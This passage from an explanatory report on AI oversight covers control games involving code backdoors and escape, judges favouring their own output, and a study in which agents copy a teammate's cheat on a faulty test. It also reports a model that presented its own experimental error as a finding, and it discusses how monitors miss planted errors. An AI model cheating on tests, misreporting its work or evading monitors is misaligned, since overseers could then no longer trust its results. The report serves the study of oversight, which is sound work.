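| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Escape from a company | 9.4% |

Every step in the chain has to work, so three steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time will all succeed only 51 percent of the time. Debate did best because more capable judges chose better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

These success rates are projections from curves fitted to games between models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4o. Pretending to escape in a story is also very different from actually escaping. The backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. The gap between debate and the other games is probably more informative than any single percentage.

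A developer choosing an overseer therefore faces a tradeoff, because a much weaker model may not understand the work, but the models strong enough to understand it seem to share more of each other's errors.

### Whether models favor their own work

A model that judges its own work may prefer it to better work by people, or miss mistakes in it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. Hong found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding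 about the models it was testing.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Models also favored answers from their own family, by about the same amount. Telling them who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the authors' names offers little protection.

Other researchers doubt that models favor their own work because it is their own. A model that answers a hard question wrongly and then approves its answer may have made the same mistake twice. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats one from a similarly capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten recent models gave their own work and others' work. Three models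 scored their own work significantly higher and two scored it significantly lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences.

For oversight, a judge's ability to recognize its own mistakes matters more than whether it recognizes its own work. A company can avoid self-preference by using a different model as the judge, but that will not help much if both models share the same misunderstanding.

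### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also start to fail in the same way by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

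Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer Vaid added rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents worked better. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after a second.

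In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so the cheating did not always continue. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one that the system had accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so results may differ for other kinds of work.

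A developer that tested these agents one at a time would have expected little cheating. An overseer's mistakes can also multiply, because each cheat it accepts becomes an example for other agents. Agents also copied some rejected work, so keeping that work out of the shared record might help.

### Regulators and firms that use the same supplier

In the Cambridge survey of financial regulators and firms, 76 percent of industry respondents and 48 percent of regulators used OpenAI's models. If regulators and firms chose their suppliers independently, both would use OpenAI's models in about 36 percent of regulator-firm pairs. A bank might use a model to explain why it refused a loan, and its supervisor might use a related model to check the explanation. If both models misread the same lending rule, the supervisor could approve a refusal that broke the rule.

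These figures show exposure to a common supplier, and the survey did not observe any failure of this kind. Two organizations can use different models from the same supplier for different tasks, and many regulators use AI only to summarize documents. If the results for leading models also hold for financial supervision, switching suppliers may not make a regulator's errors much more independent of a firm's. A regulator could look for shared errors by having staff check a sample of cases that its own tool and a firm's tool both accept.

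### What tests of an overseer can establish

A monitor that finds every planted backdoor may still overlook a falsified test result, because planting backdoors tests only whether the monitor can find backdoors. If a company uses AI to write the planted errors, the AI may leave out the kinds of errors that both it and the overseer fail to recognize.

Checking random cases covers every kind of error that people can recognize. If people check n random cases and find no error that the overseer missed, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses an error in fewer than about 3/n of all cases. This is because, if the overseer misses an error in a fraction p of cases, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. With 3,000 cases, the limit is 0.1 percent. Finding one missed error would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent. At ten minutes each, the checks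 would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of work.

A missed-error rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 missed errors over a million tasks. The rate is also a share of all cases, and most of those may contain no error to miss. If one case in 10,000 contains an error, an overseer that catches nothing would pass the 3,000-case test about 74 percent of the time. A company therefore also needs to plant errors to test whether the overseer can catch errors at all.

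The limit also assumes that reviewers are right. If they recognize only half of the errors that the overseer missed, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent. If they wrongly report an error in 2 percent of cases, they will report about 60 false errors in a sample of 3,000, and somebody will have to work out which reported errors, if any, are real. Reviewers can't judge cases well enough for this test when their own error rate is higher than the rate they want to measure and nobody can reliably settle the doubtful cases. Developers can check for this problem by giving reviewers cases with known answers, or by having several experts review the same case separately.

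Reviewers who rely on AI to understand a case may not provide an independent check either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists to analyze data with an AI agent. For each of four decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose the agent's favored option 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Because both options were defensible, the experiment does not show that the specialists would have accepted an error.

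Some errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. In their tests, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11 percent were false.

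The check fails when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims both models accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.
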